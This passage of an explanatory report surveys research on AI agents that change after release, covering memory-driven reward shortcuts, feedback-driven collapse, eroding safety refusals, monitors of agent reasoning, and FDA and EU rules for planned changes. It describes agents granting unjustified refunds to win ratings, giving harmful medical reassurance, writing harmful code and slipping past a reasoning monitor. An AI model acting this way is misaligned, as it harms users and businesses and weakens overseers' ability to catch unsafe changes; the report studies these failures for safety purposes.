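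An agent that can act for its users has more direct ways to influence a rating. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated customer service agent that saved its past interactions and consulted them later. Its safety was stable until it granted one customer's unreasonable request for a refund and received a high rating. It then adopted the rule that refunds bring high ratings, and its safety collapsed at round 60 of 100. The customer may have been sincerely pleased, but the business paid for the refund that earned the rating.

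The team also gave seven leading models hand-written histories in which a questionable shortcut had earned good feedback. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro were among those that followed the shortcut against the interests of users or the business in more than 60 per cent of cases. Without the histories, none of the models did so. In one medical case, Gemini reassured a person who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. The histories were designed to tempt the models, so the rates are weak evidence of how often ordinary use would teach models to take such shortcuts.

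### When a small model improves or decays

Errors in feedback can also build up over weeks. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, followed small models through 127 runs, some of which lasted a simulated year. In most of them, a model with 600 million weights worked as a shopping assistant in WebShop, the simulated store. It attempted 30 tasks a day, and each night it trained an adapter on the attempts that a judge had accepted. The first experiment compared different judges, with scores out of 100 on tasks reserved for testing:

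| What decides which attempts to learn from | Day 7 | Day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| The true result | 62 | 63 |
| The user's stated verdict, read without error | – | 42 |
| The model's own judgement | 55 | 27 |
| The model's own judgement after reading the user's reaction | 45 | 23 |
| No learning | – | 14 |

A model that judged its own work learned quickly and then lost most of its gains. For a year, Kongsilp ran the version that also read the user's reaction. Its score peaked at 52 around day 6, was back at its starting value of 15 by day 14, and ended the year at 5. A model that learned from true results stayed between 55 and 64 from the second week on. Four adapter designs failed to prevent the decline.

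The skill being learned was the very basic one of buying anything at all. Before training, the model bought something in only 19 per cent of test tasks. After two weeks of learning from true results, it did so in 99 per cent, though its purchases matched the requests no better than before. A model that collapsed had mostly stopped buying.

Kongsilp then tried a separate judge, a frozen model given only the request and the user's reaction. It worked moderately well with users who spoke plainly. With more realistic users, a second version of the judge scored politeness as approval. For example, it gave the top score when a shopper asked for loafers, got nothing, thanked the assistant warmly for trying and left. Three of five runs collapsed after learning from one to three such failures on the first night.

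The third version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict on the result. On recorded reactions, this cut the share of give-ups and polite complaints that the judge read as success from 15.8 to 1.0 per cent. Four of five runs scored between 53 and 60 on day 14 but only between 9 and 22 by day 60, even though at least 90 per cent of the attempts they learned from were real successes. Clear approval was rare, so they learned from about two attempts a day, while the model with access to true results learned from about 20. Kongsilp considers this shortage of attempts to learn from a possible cause of the decline but has not tested it.

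Even a judge that interprets users' reactions correctly cannot recover information the users never had. In a customer service test, the result of each request was in a database that the simulated customers could not see. They often thanked the agent for work it had not done, and 80 per cent of the conversations that the judge accepted were failures. Over 30 days of training on the judge's decisions, the success rate of a model with 1.7 billion weights fell from 23 to 4 per cent. Training on true results also lowered it, to 13 per cent. About three quarters of those training examples came from airline tasks, and the model got worse at other tasks, which looks like forgetting.

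Across 97 two-week shopping runs, models with more failures among their lessons ended with lower scores (rank correlation −0.81). This is partly circular, because a model that has collapsed produces only failures to learn from. The first night is a cleaner test, since every model starts at about the same level. In seven of the 20 runs with a separate judge, the model learned from a failure that night, and six of those runs ended at 3 or below. Only one of the other thirteen ended below 28, and its model never learned from anything.

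All the users were simulated, and Kongsilp designed the shoppers. The models that learned from true results also trained without second attempts, which may explain part of their advantage. The experiments are good evidence that a few wrong lessons early on can ruin a small model. A larger model, or one that pools feedback from thousands of people before each update, might be less fragile.

### Safety behaviour that wears away

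An agent can become better at its job and less safe at the same time, even if it learns only from harmless work. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent collect strategies from three rounds of ordinary software repair, without changing its weights. They then asked it to write harmful code, with and without those strategies. Its refusal rate was 99.4 per cent without the strategies and 54.4 per cent with them, while the share of requests in which it produced the harmful code rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent.

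Other kinds of self-modification had similar effects. When agents built a tool for one task and reused it where security mattered, 65.5 per cent of their attempts were unsafe on average across eight models. Models that trained on tasks they had made up also became less safe, although the tasks contained nothing explicitly harmful.

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents notes from harmless tasks only, and all seven models they tested became more likely to carry out harmful requests. With GPT-4o, the success rate of harmful browser tasks rose from 37 to 51 per cent. An equally long prompt without notes produced 38 per cent, so the content of the notes mattered much more than their length. The notes explained how to complete tasks but seldom when to refuse them, and retrieving more notes made the agents less safe. Saving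 examples of refusals helped, but the agents also began to refuse harmless requests.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared personal assistants that could rewrite their own instructions, memory or tools with copies that could not. The assistants that changed themselves behaved unsafely in 43.9 per cent of 720 tests, and the fixed copies in none. These results exaggerate the difference, because the team used an automated search for cases in which the changing assistant failed and the fixed one stayed safe. Across all 3,435 attempts in the search, which give a fairer comparison, the changing assistants failed 1,105 times (32 per cent) and the fixed ones 833 times (24 per cent). Both rates may still differ from those in normal use, because the search was designed to find failures.

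In the 720 tests, the changing assistants also completed more tasks (47.2 per cent compared with 35.7 per cent). Some of the harm came from shortcuts. For example, one rewritten tool removed private details only on request, when it should have removed them by default.

The remedies in these studies help but do not restore the original level of safety. When Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its notes as references and make an independent decision, refusals rose from 54.4 to 66.9 per cent. Das and colleagues tested a monitor that read the agent's written reasoning and found that it stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught only 54.8 per cent of the harm when the agent had been changing its tools, because the reasoning could look harmless even when the tool was faulty.

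### Testing a system that keeps changing

A safety test result may no longer apply after the system changes, and small losses in safety can add up even if none looks serious on its own. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives an example in which each update removes 1 per cent of the system's remaining compliance with safety rules. After 50 updates, the total loss is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 per cent. With an update every five hours, that would take about ten days. The figures are illustrative, not measured, and real updates could also make a system safer.

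Regression tests like Cursor's could pass all 50 of those updates if they compared each version only with the one before, because a loss of 1 per cent is hard to distinguish from chance variation. Two versions that both have a true score of 90 per cent will typically differ by about 1.3 points if each answers a separate set of 1,000 questions. It is safer to compare every version with one fixed version that people have examined thoroughly. If the developer allows a total loss of 3 per cent and can measure the loss precisely, the fourth update in the example fails.

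Regression tests also cover only what somebody thought to measure. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking a release over behaviour problems even when A/B results look good. It also plans to let some volunteers try certain models before release.

For agents that keep notes, *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends checking the update as well as the resulting agent, and in particular whether the update gives old information a new role. In the refund example, a record that a customer was pleased with a refund is harmless. It becomes dangerous when the agent turns it into a rule, and more dangerous if the rule lets the agent pay refunds without asking. A reviewer or a program could stop the change at either step.

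If a bad version is released, the developer can *roll back* to an earlier one. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to do this safely, several times as long as one of Composer's update cycles. Restoring the old weights does not undo actions the bad version has already taken, such as issuing a refund or sending an email. If the agent keeps notes, its owner must also restore the earlier notes and tools, or the old model will read the same bad lessons. The developer may also need to remove the bad version's records from the data for the next update.

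Developers can also limit what a system may change. Kongsilp froze the separate judge so that the model could not alter how its work was scored. An assistant's owner might let it rewrite its working methods but not its permissions, its privacy settings or the rules for when it must ask for confirmation. Shao and colleagues suggest scanning each new tool for security flaws and checking it again before reuse in a new setting, though they have not tested this. Such limits could have kept the step that removes private details switched on. They would do less to prevent the loss of refusals, because the notes that caused it broke no rule and contained nothing harmful.

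### Rules for systems that learn after release

Medical regulators have turned limits like these into a formal procedure. In the United States, a manufacturer can submit a *predetermined change control plan* to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews it together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application for each one. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and assess their impact.

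A plan for software that reads chest X-rays might allow retraining every year on images from new scanners, provided the software still finds 95 per cent of tumours in a set of images reserved for testing. Extending the software to another disease would probably fall outside the plan. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that some modifications still require a new submission.

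The FDA issued the final version of this guidance in August 2025 and does not appear to have replaced it. Regulators elsewhere may follow a similar approach, since an international forum of device regulators has finalised principles for such plans, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*. The FDA's wider guidance on managing AI devices throughout their lives has been a draft since January 2025. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year include finishing it and drafting advice on generative AI.

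A plan works best when the manufacturer can say in advance what will change, which is harder for generative models whose outputs vary widely. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to assess such devices before release and monitor them afterwards. Crowell (2026) explains in *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* that the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release and rely more on later monitoring. Lenz (2026) stresses in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA's discussion paper is neither draft nor final guidance.

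The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to planned changes. Its strictest requirements apply to *high-risk* systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants. As published in 2024, the Act has two provisions for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. One of them, in Article 15, requires developers to remove, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's later inputs. A hiring system that recommends mainly graduates of one university could create such a *feedback loop*, because the employer would then collect results mainly about those graduates.

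Under the other provision, in Article 43, a change does not count as a substantial modification, and so does not require a new assessment, if the provider determined it in advance and documented it for the system's first assessment. Like an American plan, this lets a system change within limits already examined.

These requirements do not apply yet. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that an amending regulation moved the deadline for standalone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 but left their obligations on risk management, data and human oversight unchanged. High-risk systems built into regulated products have until August 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the amendments largely cosmetic and argues that they mainly bought the EU time. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) confirms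 that other parts of the Act are already in force.

General chatbots and coding agents mostly fall outside both the high-risk provisions and the FDA's plans, so neither system of advance approval for planned changes would normally cover an update like the one that made GPT-4o flatter its users. The AI Act regulates the general-purpose models behind these products separately, according to the models' capabilities.
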